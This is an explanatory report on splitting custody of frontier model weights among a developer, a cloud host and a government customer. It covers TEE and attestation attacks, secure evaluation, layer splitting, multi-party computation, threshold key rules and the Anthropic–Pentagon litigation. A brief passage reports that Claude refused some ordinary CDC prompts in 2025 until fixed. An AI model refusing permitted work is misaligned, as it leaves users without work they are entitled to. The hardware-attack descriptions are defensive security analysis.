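The attacker taps the bus by inserting a device called an interposer between a memory board and its slot. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built the equipment for TEE.fail for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components, according to CyberInsider. Battering RAM instead uses the interposer to make several addresses lead to the same physical place in memory, so that an attacker can reach protected data by a route the processor doesn't guard. *TEE Anchor* traces both attacks to deterministic encryption.

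### What a stolen attestation key allows

Stealing a server's attestation key is worse than reading its memory, because the thief can then sign false reports. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also showed how someone with those keys could get past NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE.

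For R7, the agency's technicians could fit an interposer to one server and extract its attestation key. They then set up an unprotected server and use the key to sign a report stating that the approved image is running in a genuine TEE. The verifier finds a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, so the broker sends the weight key and the technicians copy a terabyte of readable weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether the chip or a thief produced it, and that OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

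*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose members rely on SGX, and received the secret seed that the network shares among its members. The researchers recommended that such networks require separate permission to become a trusted member, rather than admitting anyone with valid evidence.

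A developer can easily follow this advice because it knows its customers. It can reject evidence from any chip outside its list of approved machines, so an attacker cannot use a key stolen from a server elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation endorse particular machines, in addition to the chip maker's signature. Neither measure helps when the compromised chip belongs to the customer and is therefore already approved.

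Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, SecurityWeek reported, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. According to *TEE Anchor*, a fix requires changes to the encryption engine inside the processor. Intel's consumer version of SGX had resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption at every write, but TEE.fail affects every Intel server processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable.

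Thiergart and colleagues observe that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. This is reasonable when the adversary is a hacker in another country or another tenant of the same cloud. But it doesn't cover the situation NVIDIA designed its system for, in which the customer owns the building that houses the hardware.

*TEE Anchor* argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an intruder would have to get in and install the device. Guards do make this much harder for an outsider or a lone technician, but a host's management can order its own staff to take a server offline for "maintenance", and the guards will let them in. A government agency can do the same. A TEE therefore protects the weights fairly well against individuals who can't open the machine, but poorly against an organisation that possesses it and has decided to copy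 the weights.

The developer can make such a decision harder to hide. It can deliver the servers in sealed cabinets, monitor every shutdown and send its own staff to inspect the memory slots without notice. Requiring two people, one from each organisation, to open a cabinet would address the 45 minutes in which an attacker is at work. The cryptography provides none of these protections. They resemble what the Americans did at the Jupiter launch sites, and have the same weakness if the ally controls access to the site.

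### An attack that needs only software

The May 2026 attack is more worrying for cloud hosts because it doesn't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a two-stage attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The first stage, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run any code on the small security processor inside the chip. The second, BadFuse, uses faulty access controls to read a secret seed from the chip's fuses, tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently.

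The chip derives its attestation keys from that seed, so anyone who has it can sign reports for that chip showing any firmware version the verifier requires. The seed is stored in fuses that a software update can't change, so an update can't restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked. A developer would do best to leave Milan processors off its approved list.

The *Unmitigated Risk* timeline includes earlier software attacks, such as CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and TDXdown and Heckler, which hit TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD used an insecure hash to check updates to its processors' internal code, so an attacker could load malicious updates. Manufacturers can often patch such flaws, and AMD has introduced selective mitigations for some attacks on memory. But with roughly one serious discovery a year,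 a developer that sends weights out for three years should expect at least one to affect its customer's machines.

Milan is an older generation, so a developer could require newer processors. Longer-term remedies would make the GPU independent of the server's processor. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and the main processor needn't be trusted. Such a chip would have remained secure after the loss of a processor's attestation key. It would still need physical protection, and the draft warns that such hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chip makers for them while new chips are still being designed.

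### Evaluating a model without seeing it

TEEs can also let outsiders test a model without receiving its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes an impasse in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. The paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists model theft among seven categories of risk and distinguishes evaluators who can only query a model from those with access to its weights, architecture and training data.

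An evaluator has secrets too. Suppose it has written 2,000 questions that test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer sees them, it can train the next model to pass, and the questions may themselves be dangerous to publish. The developer won't hand over R7, and the evaluator won't hand over the questions. With a TEE they could proceed like this:

1. They agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and outputs only the number of failures. Both read the code and compute its measurement.
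2. They run the program in a TEE on a machine that belongs to neither of them.
3. Each checks the attestation with its own verifier. The developer then releases the weight key, and the evaluator releases the key to its questions.
4. The program prints the result, and the TEE erases everything else.

A result between 0 and 2,000 carries about 11 bits, so even a party that had hidden a malicious instruction in the program could smuggle out only that much per run through the result, compared with the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte model. The parties also have to limit the number of runs and keep the program from leaking data in other ways, such as through its timing.

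A score alone is often not enough. Evaluators want to read the answers to find out why the model failed, and a developer that disputes the score will want to see the questions. Reading the answers shows the evaluator some of the model's behaviour but not its weights, which is an acceptable trade-off. Once the developer has seen the questions, though, they can't be reused in later tests, so the evaluator could disclose a few dozen and keep the rest secret.

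The evaluator also needs to know that it tested the model the public will use, because a developer could supply a safer version for the test. The program can output the hash of the weights along with the score. If the live service later produces attested evidence with the same hash, it is using the same weights. This check works only if the service also runs in a TEE.

The owner of the machine could fit an interposer and collect both secrets, so the choice of host matters as much as the program. A cloud company that has invested in the developer, or that sells a competing model, would be a poor host.

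## Running a model that no participant holds in full

A TEE hides the weights from the machine's operator, but the complete weights are still in hardware that one organisation owns and can open. In the strongest form of split custody, several organisations each do part of the computation, and the complete weights never exist in one place.

### Dividing the layers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Large models already run as blocks of layers, called stages, on different machines. Suppose release R7 has 60 layers. The developer could run layers 1 to 20, the cloud host 21 to 40 and the government customer 41 to 60, each on its own hardware. Each token would pass through all three organisations, and none would have more than a third of the weights.

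The messages between participants are small. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B represents each token by 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Delay matters more than message size. If a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between sites, three crossings add 60 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 16 tokens a second. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier decentralised system that reached six tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model.

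Each organisation can stop the model by switching off its block, but a power cut at any of the three sites would also stop it. The arrangement also exposes the customer's work, because whoever runs the first layers sees the questions. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that researchers have also reconstructed inputs from the intermediate values. The developer still has the original weights from training, so dividing the layers protects the weights only from the host and the customer, unless the developer erases the original or the parties train the model in pieces from the start.

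Someone with two of the three blocks could try to train a replacement for the third. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) called this the model completion problem in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. They gave an attacker part of a trained model and either all the training data or the simulator the model had learned in, then measured how much training it took to recover the original performance. In their image recognition and video game tests, the difficulty depended mainly on the type and location of the missing parameters, not on their number. A party that lacks a third of R7 might therefore need much less than a third of the original training to replace it.

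### Collecting the pieces over time

Long and colleagues designed their system for a public network whose members lend computers to train and run a model. The network assigns computers to stages of the model at random, so a member with few computers can't get every stage at once. But that member can eventually collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names to receive different stages.

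If an attacker controls a fraction *p* of the computers, and the network keeps *R* copies of each of *S* stages, the chance that he has seen every stage after *T* rounds of assignment is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*)]^*S*.

If a model is split into ten stages, and three computers chosen at random hold each stage in each round, a participant who controls 0.1% of the computers has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of collecting every stage within 100 rounds. That chance rises to about 60% after 1,000 rounds and 98% after 2,000.

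The developer, host and customer wouldn't keep leaving and rejoining, but a spy could copy the host's block this spring and the customer's next year. The blocks would still fit together because the weights don't change. People who hold shares of a key face the same problem when a thief steals the shares one at a time, and they solve it by refreshing the shares. Long and colleagues refresh the blocks in a similar way.

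### Transforms that cancel out

Take two linear layers held by different participants. The first multiplies an input *X* by its weight matrix *V*, and the second multiplies the result by its weight matrix *U*, so the output is *XVU*. To change both matrices without changing the output, they do the following:

1. The first participant generates a random square matrix *T* that has an inverse, *T*⁻¹.
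2. It replaces *V* with *VT* and sends *T* and *T*⁻¹ to the second participant.
3. The second participant replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*.
4. Both erase *T* and *T*⁻¹.

The output is the same as before, because a matrix and its inverse cancel out:

*X*(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *XV*(*TT*⁻¹)*U* = *XVU*.

For example, let *V* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *U* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the first participant sends (1, 2) and the second computes (4, 2). Now let *T* turn any pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rows of *V* become (−2, 1) and (−4, 3), and the rows of *U* become (−1, −1) and (2, 0). The first participant now sends (−2, 1), and the second still computes (4, 2). A thief who combines the new *V* with the old *U* gets (−3, 1) instead of (4, 2).

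To make the two matrices fit, the thief would need the product of all the transforms applied between the two thefts. A participant knows the transform for the step it took part in, so it could match blocks from adjacent steps. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before joining.

Real models have non-linear operations between their matrices, but the method only has to change the weights on either side of each boundary. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also add each layer's input to its output, so a block's weights depend on the transforms at both of its boundaries. An attacker therefore has to collect all the stages within three consecutive steps. The chance of doing so in *T* steps is roughly (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*. With the same 0.1% of computers, three copies and ten stages, the chance is less than one in a hundred trillion after a million steps, which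 take nearly a year at one transform every 30 seconds.

### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to the language models Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, changed by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which uses less memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. They solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of each block on disk, applying the transforms to that copy and loading a rounded version onto the GPU.

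With a transform every 30 seconds, the 1-billion-parameter model answered about 3% more slowly, sent 0.1% more data and used 10% more GPU memory. At that rate, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days. The analysis suggests that the error in the high-precision copy grows in proportion to the number of transforms, so longer runs may also work.

The experiments also covered a thief who copied every block, but at different times. The model stitched together from these blocks had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as an untrained one. Training it until its perplexity fell to 20 took about 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to that level, and reaching 17 took about 80%. If the 60% also held for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million to train, the thief would have to spend about $47 million. Nobody has tested this at such a scale. The experiments simulated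 the network on a single machine, so they left out real connections and leaks through timing.

### Three parties instead of thousands

These results assume that no coalition has nearly enough computers to hold every stage. Long and colleagues want 3*pR* to stay below about 0.2. For three equal organisations, *p* is one third, so 3*pR* is at least 1 even with a single copy of each stage. If the network assigned three stages to them at random, each organisation would have a 35% chance of seeing all three within any three steps.

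The organisations would therefore have to keep the same blocks permanently. But in the R7 example, the host's block is in the middle, so the host sees every transform at both boundaries. The host is supposed to erase them, but nobody can verify that it does. If it keeps them, it can convert a block stolen from the developer in March and one stolen from the customer in September to the same date.

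The customer could work out the missing transforms by another route. It could copy the host's block in March, record the numbers arriving from the developer for a few thousand tokens of its own questions, and copy the developer's block in September. It could then put the same questions through the developer's block and compare the results with the March recording. The two sets of numbers differ only by the transforms applied in between, so with enough tokens it could solve for the transforms. Long and colleagues judged attacks that rely on repeated inputs impractical in a public network, where requests go to different computers at random, but a government customer writes its own questions and can repeat them.

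Both attacks require thefts from the other two organisations, so the transforms would still help against an outside spy who steals the blocks months apart. They protect much less against a participant. The parties could generate and erase the transforms inside TEEs, but they would again depend on hardware that its owner can open.

### Computing on secret-shared weights

When organisations divide a model by layers, each can read the weights in its own block. In secure multi-party computation, they instead split every weight into secret shares, so none of them can read any weight. They compute on the shares without reassembling the weights.

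Addition is easy, because each party can add its own shares. For multiplication, the parties need random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the host and the customer want to multiply a weight, 6, by an input, 9, with all arithmetic modulo 97. They also hold shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*:

| Number | Host's share | Customer's share | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
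| Weight | 50 | 53 | 6 |
| Input | 70 | 36 | 9 |
| *a* | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| *b* | 90 | 38 | 31 |
| *c* = *ab* | 60 | 75 | 38 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight, and its share of *b* from its share of the input. They exchange the results and add them up, getting 83 for the weight minus *a* and 75 for the input minus *b*. Because *a* and *b* are random and the parties use them only once, these totals reveal neither the weight nor the input.
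2. The weight is *a* + 83 and the input is *b* + 75, so their product is *c* + 83*b* + 75*a* + 83 × 75. Each party works out the first three terms from its own shares, and the host adds the last.
3. The host gets 30 and the customer gets 24. Together they make 54, which is 6 × 9.

Real systems multiply whole matrices this way in a single exchange. Non-linear operations, such as turning a list of scores into probabilities, are much harder and can take many exchanges. Matrix multiplication is most of the work on ordinary chips, but Das and colleagues explain that the non-linear steps account for most of the overhead under these methods.

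### The cost per token

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that run transformers under cryptographic protection. This table gives their published times for one token and the reviewers' projections for larger models:

| System | Participants | Measured, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer that supplies random keys | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
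| PUMA | Three parties on a fast local network | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | A client and a server | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. PUMA, the closest match to a setup with a developer, a host and a customer, takes about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). The lower figure in the table leaves out the time spent processing the question. At the speed projected for a 405-billion-parameter model, a 100-token answer would take almost 11 days.

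SIGMA looks much faster partly because its times exclude preparation. For models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the dealer must supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys per query, many times the size of the model. At 70 billion parameters, the keys would take up a projected 1.4 terabytes and need about 20 minutes to send over a 9.4-gigabit link.

The reviewers checked their method by using results from smaller models to predict the time for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was within 8% of the measured time. But 405 billion parameters is 31 times the largest size they measured, so the last column shows only the rough scale of the problem.

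The largest model that anyone had run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and the record was still 13 billion in July 2026. Public models have passed a trillion parameters, almost 80 times as many. Papers on some newer systems report larger models, but these systems do less computation per token or protect less. One has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token, and another reaches 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model.

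Recent gains have been smaller. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time SIGMA took to process a 128-token passage with BERT-large, a model with about a third of a billion parameters, from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds on two modern GPUs. Each run still needed 37 gigabytes of keys. Adding organisations also slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two to four parties roughly doubled the time for one toy network and quadrupled it for another, not counting network delay.

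Security in 55 of the 62 systems depends on every participant following the protocol and only trying to learn from what it sees. An organisation that wants to steal the weights has no reason to follow the protocol. Three-party designs like PUMA also depend on the parties not pooling what they know.

Some designers save time by letting a participant see intermediate values in shuffled order and process them normally. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports an attack that realigns the shuffled values and extracts the weights. The attack worked on small models and became less accurate as they grew, but a developer shouldn't rely on the lower accuracy to protect a frontier model.

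Secure multi-party computation could already suit a small model, such as a classifier the size of BERT, that handles a few valuable requests. It is far too slow for R7.

### Keeping back a small part of the model

An owner could also give the customer almost all of the model and withhold a small part that the model needs to work well. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes designs for "open-access, monetizable and loyal" models, which customers run themselves but which need the owner's permission for every question. In one, called Melange, a TEE or a small encrypted computation protects a core, and scrambled code makes the rest hard to alter. If the permission check is a separate step, the customer can delete it. Cheng and colleagues prove that even without this weakness, no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and queries, because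 the authorised answers are enough to reconstruct what the model does. The owner therefore has to limit the number of questions. The missing part may also be easy to retrain, since the results of Martic and colleagues suggest that its size is a poor guide to the difficulty. On an isolated government network, the owner would have no connection through which to grant permission.

Researchers have also broken related designs, in which a TEE disguises the weights, an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and the TEE then corrects the results. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak, a scheme designed to resist an earlier attack. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in schemes that prepare their masking noise in advance.

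OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, withholds no part of the model. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model and later puts the questions to public services to check whether any is running it without permission. A 7-billion-parameter model could learn about 1,000 pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. If the developer put different pairs into each copy of R7, it could identify which holder had leaked a stolen copy, which the custody ledger can't do. The developer would first have to find someone running the stolen copy who would let it question the model.

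## A worked division of custody among developer, cloud host and government customer

Cryptography that hides the weights from every participant is too slow for a one-terabyte model, so all of release R7 has to run on one organisation's hardware in one building. The parties can still divide control of the key, the machines and entry to the building.

Suppose a government agency wants to run R7 in a classified data centre with no connection to the internet. The agency owns the building and the network and employs the guards. A cloud host owns the servers and employs the people who run them. The developer supplies the model and keeps a small on-site office with cleared staff, because it can't approve anything remotely on an isolated network.

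Each party keeps one share of a joint private key in its own HSM inside the building, and two of its employees must cooperate to change that HSM's settings. The parties use threshold decryption, so they never assemble the joint key.

### From delivery to destruction

| Step | Who acts | Who watches | What the watcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | A developer courier and an agency courier, with an encrypted drive | Each other | An opened or swapped package |
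| Receipt | Host's custodian, who computes the file's hash | Agency's custodian, with the ledger entry | A damaged or substituted file |
| Key ceremony | Each party, generating its own share | The other two | A substituted public key |
| Start-up | Host's operator, who starts the approved software | Each party's own verifier | Altered software or an unlisted chip |
| Maintenance | Host's technician, after a shutdown | One developer employee and one agency employee | A device fitted to the memory |
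| Update | Developer, who delivers a new version | Agency's testers | Changed or missing abilities |
| Withdrawal | Developer or agency, which gives notice | The other two | Servers that keep running after the deadline |
| Destruction | Each party, erasing its own share | The other two | A share or a disk that somebody kept |

The drive travels without a key, so anyone who steals it from the couriers gets only encrypted weights. The developer would still record the loss in the ledger, retire that copy's weight key and send a new file encrypted with a new key.

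The key ceremony needs the most care. It produces a joint public key, which the developer uses at its own premises to encrypt the weight key for the site. If the agency substituted its own public key, the developer would unknowingly encrypt the weight key for the agency alone. The developer's officer therefore records the public key's hash during the ceremony and carries it back to the developer herself. The encrypted weight key can then travel on an ordinary disc, because nobody can decrypt it without enough of the shares.

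When a server starts, each party's HSM sends its partial result only if that party's own verifier accepts the server's evidence. If people had to approve every restart, the developer would need at least nine cleared employees to keep two on site around the clock. Instead, the developer can set its HSM to answer requests from listed machines running the approved software until a date 180 days ahead, and move that date forward every month. People then approve only changes, such as a new machine or software version.

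Maintenance gives the host a chance to copy the weights, because some attacks on TEEs require opening the server. To guard against attacks that need only software, the developer has to keep vulnerable chips off its list of machines and approve security updates promptly. A site with 200 servers, each needing a repair every two years, would open about two a week. The host could keep spare servers running and do all repairs on one afternoon a week, so that the developer and the agency each have to send a witness only then. The witnesses check the memory slots before anyone closes the cabinet. Each should know what an interposer looks like, just as the Air Force wanted its second person to recognise a wrong step.

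A new version, R8, arrives as a new file with its own weight key. The agency tests it on separate machines while R7 keeps running, and it needs a contractual right to stay on R7 if the tests go badly. To withdraw the model, the developer stops extending the expiry date, and its HSM stops responding 180 days later.

### Three rules for the key

The parties could require approval from all three, from any two, or from the developer plus either of the others. Shamir's scheme can enforce the any-two rule. To require the developer plus either of the others, the parties can split the key into two shares, with the developer holding one and the host and the agency holding identical copies of the other. The host and the agency together then learn no more about the key than either does alone.

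If each party is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chances of being able to use the key are:

- all three: 0.99³ = 97.0%
- any two: 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%
- developer plus either other: 0.99 × (1 − 0.01²) = 99.0%

Over a year, the key would be unavailable for about 260 hours if all three parties must approve, 88 hours if the developer and one other must, and under 3 hours if any two can. These gaps matter only when a server has to restart. With one unplanned restart a month, the operators would have to wait about once in three years under the first rule, once in eight years under the second and once in 280 years under the third. The last figure is unrealistic because a power cut or a fire in the building would stop all three HSMs at once.

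The next table covers the encrypted weights kept on site. "Copy" means getting readable weights by releasing the key to a machine of one's choice, "run" means starting the model on some machine, and "stop" means keeping it from running on site. The host can always stop the model by switching off its servers, as can the agency by cutting the power.

| Who acts | All three must approve | Any two | Developer plus either other |
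|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop | Nothing | Stop |
| Host | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Agency | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Developer and host | Stop | Copy, run, stop | Copy, run, stop |
| Developer and agency | Stop | Copy, run, stop | Copy, run, stop |
| Host and agency | Stop | Copy, run, stop | Stop |

These rules depend on the TEEs working. A host that opened a running server without witnesses, or exploited a flaw in its processor, might be able to copy the weights whichever rule applied.

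Requiring all three parties to consent adds little protection. It prevents the developer from copying the weights with only the host or only the agency, but the developer could give either of them the original weights anyway. It also gives the host a veto that protects nobody in particular. The choice is therefore between requiring any two parties, which lets the host and the agency take the model without the developer, and requiring the developer and one other party, which lets the developer turn the model off.

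### The developer's original copy

In every row of the table that includes the developer, the developer can already copy R7 and run it elsewhere, because it trained the model and still has the weights. The design therefore restricts only the host and the agency.

This objection is correct, but the design is still useful. The host and the agency are the ones newly receiving the weights, and a developer may refuse to deliver them without protection against both. The design also keeps the classified site from becoming an easier target than the developer's network. It doesn't protect that network, though, and a foreign intelligence service will attack whichever is weaker.

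To bind the developer as well, the parties would have to start before the model exists. A training run regularly saves the state of the model so that it can resume after a failure, and each of these checkpoints is a copy. A 90-day run that saves one every three hours produces 720 of them. Shared custody from the beginning would take roughly this:

1. An outside custodian and the developer jointly control the doors, the administrator accounts and the key store of the training cluster.
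2. The training software encrypts every checkpoint to a joint public key before it leaves protected memory, and the custodian witnesses the deletion of old ones.
3. The developer's researchers work through programs that both sides have reviewed and signed, and nobody logs in to the machines that hold readable weights.
4. Every server in the developer's commercial service gets the weight key through a joint release, just like the servers in the classified data centre.

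These measures can't cover R7, because nobody can prove that a developer kept no copy of a model it trained alone. The earliest model they could cover is one whose training hasn't started.

Even then, the developer would still have the data, the code and the people, and could train the model again. Joint control would raise the cost of a secret copy from almost nothing to that of another training run. That would deter an executive who wants to take a copy to a new employer, but it would do less to deter a company that had decided to evade the arrangement.

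The outside custodian would also have power over the developer's whole business. If the custodian were the government customer, an agency that bought one installation could halt a service with millions of users. A developer would have little commercial reason to accept any custodian on these terms, so a law would probably have to require it. An easier measure is to give an outsider a share of the key to the offline backup, which the developer rarely opens. This protects the backup from a departing executive, but it doesn't protect the weights on the developer's live servers.

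### Whether three organisations are three parties

The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos in 2025 involved fewer independent parties than this design. OpenAI had said it would work with Microsoft, a large investor in the company, and the laboratory both used the model and ran the machine. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists used the model from their desktop computers, at first for many kinds of research. The laboratory later moved the machine to a secure network for weapons work, which cut off several other projects.

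Vox reports the armed guards and locked briefcases but not whether the weights were encrypted, who held any key or how OpenAI could take the weights back. Those last three details do not appear to be public. If the laboratory loaded the weights in readable form, its administrators have controlled them ever since, and OpenAI's only protection has been its contract. The laboratory's director for high-performance computing, Gary Grider, recalled being "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". A customer that depends on a model will resist any arrangement that lets the supplier switch it off.

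The parties can test whether organisations are independent by asking who could dismiss an approver, bar the approver from the site, cut off the approver's employer's income or give that employer a legal order. At a classified site, the answer to all four questions is often the government.

The government's power over companies became visible in February 2026, when the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, fell out with Anthropic over the terms for using its model Claude. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. A cloud host with defence contracts would have had to decide within days whether to side with the Department or with Anthropic. Six months later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)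 found that Hegseth had no authority for so broad a ban.

The agency could also put pressure on the developer by revoking the clearances of the developer's staff at the data centre. The developer could not replace them quickly, and nobody would be there to witness repairs. Anthropic waited 18 months for the vetting that led to its Top Secret facility clearance. Where the developer's share is essential, the agency would also risk its own supply, because the HSM would stop responding after 180 days.

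The host and the agency are separate parties if the threat is the host's employees stealing the weights from the agency's building. They are nearly a single party if the agency itself wants a copy, because the host depends on the agency. If any two of the three custodians could authorize a copy, the agency would need only the host's consent.

### Whether a developer can alter or switch off a delivered model

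The Anthropic dispute is the best public evidence on this question, because the two sides had to argue it in court. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When it refused to give those up, the government designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Under Secretary Emil Michael justified this partly by writing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

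The California court found no support for that in the record. Neither side disputed that Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor, and that once the model is running, the company can't access, alter or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic's usage policy was a contractual limit that it had no technical means of enforcing. By the time of the ruling on 27 August, the government had retreated from its claim about backdoor access.

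Anthropic's influence lies in the next version of Claude, because it can't patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it completely. At oral argument in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the worry was about the current model or the one the department would need in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

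On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. Judge Katsas answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he also noted that the company, by its own account, builds restrictions into Claude that stop it doing certain tasks.

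Despite their different outcomes, the two rulings largely agree that a developer can't change a model inside a classified network but can decide what its replacement will and won't do. They disagree about how much the customer's own tests can catch. Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before anyone relies on it, without Anthropic's supervision. The California court pointed out that the government never explained why these tests were insufficient. Tests can readily find a refusal to do ordinary work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Testers would have much more trouble finding a behaviour that appears only in a situation they didn't think of, whichever developer made the model.

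A developer with a necessary share of the weight key would have the power that Anthropic denied having. The appeals court read the law to cover the risk that "any person" manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. A developer's key share might well count as such a risk on that reading, even if the contract discloses it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive acts and not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. Her reading would leave more room for a shared key.

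On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

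### When one government can order the whole quorum

A quorum protects the weights because its members can refuse. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. He excluded the company instead, so nobody learned whether the threat would have worked. A government with that power over the developer, contracts with the host and a share of its own could try to obtain every approval the design requires.

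Suppose each party has a 1% chance per year of agreeing to an improper copy, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is one in a million. If there is also a 0.5% chance per year of an order that binds all of them, the total chance of an improper copy is about one in 200 per year. Adding more American companies to the quorum would hardly change that figure. A foreign member would help, but few governments would let one hold a key to a classified system.

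A company can challenge an order in court, but the courts may be too slow to protect weights. Anthropic filed an emergency motion in Washington on 11 March, and the court denied it on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California judgment came in August. A court can restore a company's contracts after six months. But if a government had forced the release of a weight key in March, it would have had readable weights within minutes, and no judgment could reliably get them back.

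The quorum still has some value against compulsion, because each approver has to know about the request. If the developer's share is essential, the agency can't get the key without the developer finding out, even if it can force the developer to comply. Under an any-two rule, an agency that secured the host's cooperation and silence could copy the weights without the developer knowing.

The parties can also build in time for a court to act. Each HSM could wait 72 hours before applying any change to its list of approved machines or software, or any reduction in the waiting period itself. Restarts on machines already listed would not be delayed. An official who wanted a secret copy on another machine would then have to keep three organisations from disclosing the change for three days. The delay has to apply in emergencies too, because officials could otherwise declare an emergency to avoid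 it, so the parties should approve spare machines in advance.

### The case for a developer veto and the case against

The developer has a good claim to a veto over copying because it pays for the training and loses the most if the weights leak. Its claim to a veto over use rests partly on its knowledge of the model. In the Anthropic dispute, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the company's restrictions came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. A contract can forbid such uses, but a developer that can't see the prompts won't know when the customer breaks it. A key share would help the developer enforce the prohibition, and would give someone outside government a way to object when the customer also interprets the law.

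Hegseth objected that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer made the democratic argument that the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public and not run profit-seeking companies. His institute, which filed a brief for the government, also argued that a supplier able to withhold technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. A spy who corrupted the developer's approvers could also disable a military system without touching it, and a company in a price dispute could threaten to do the same.

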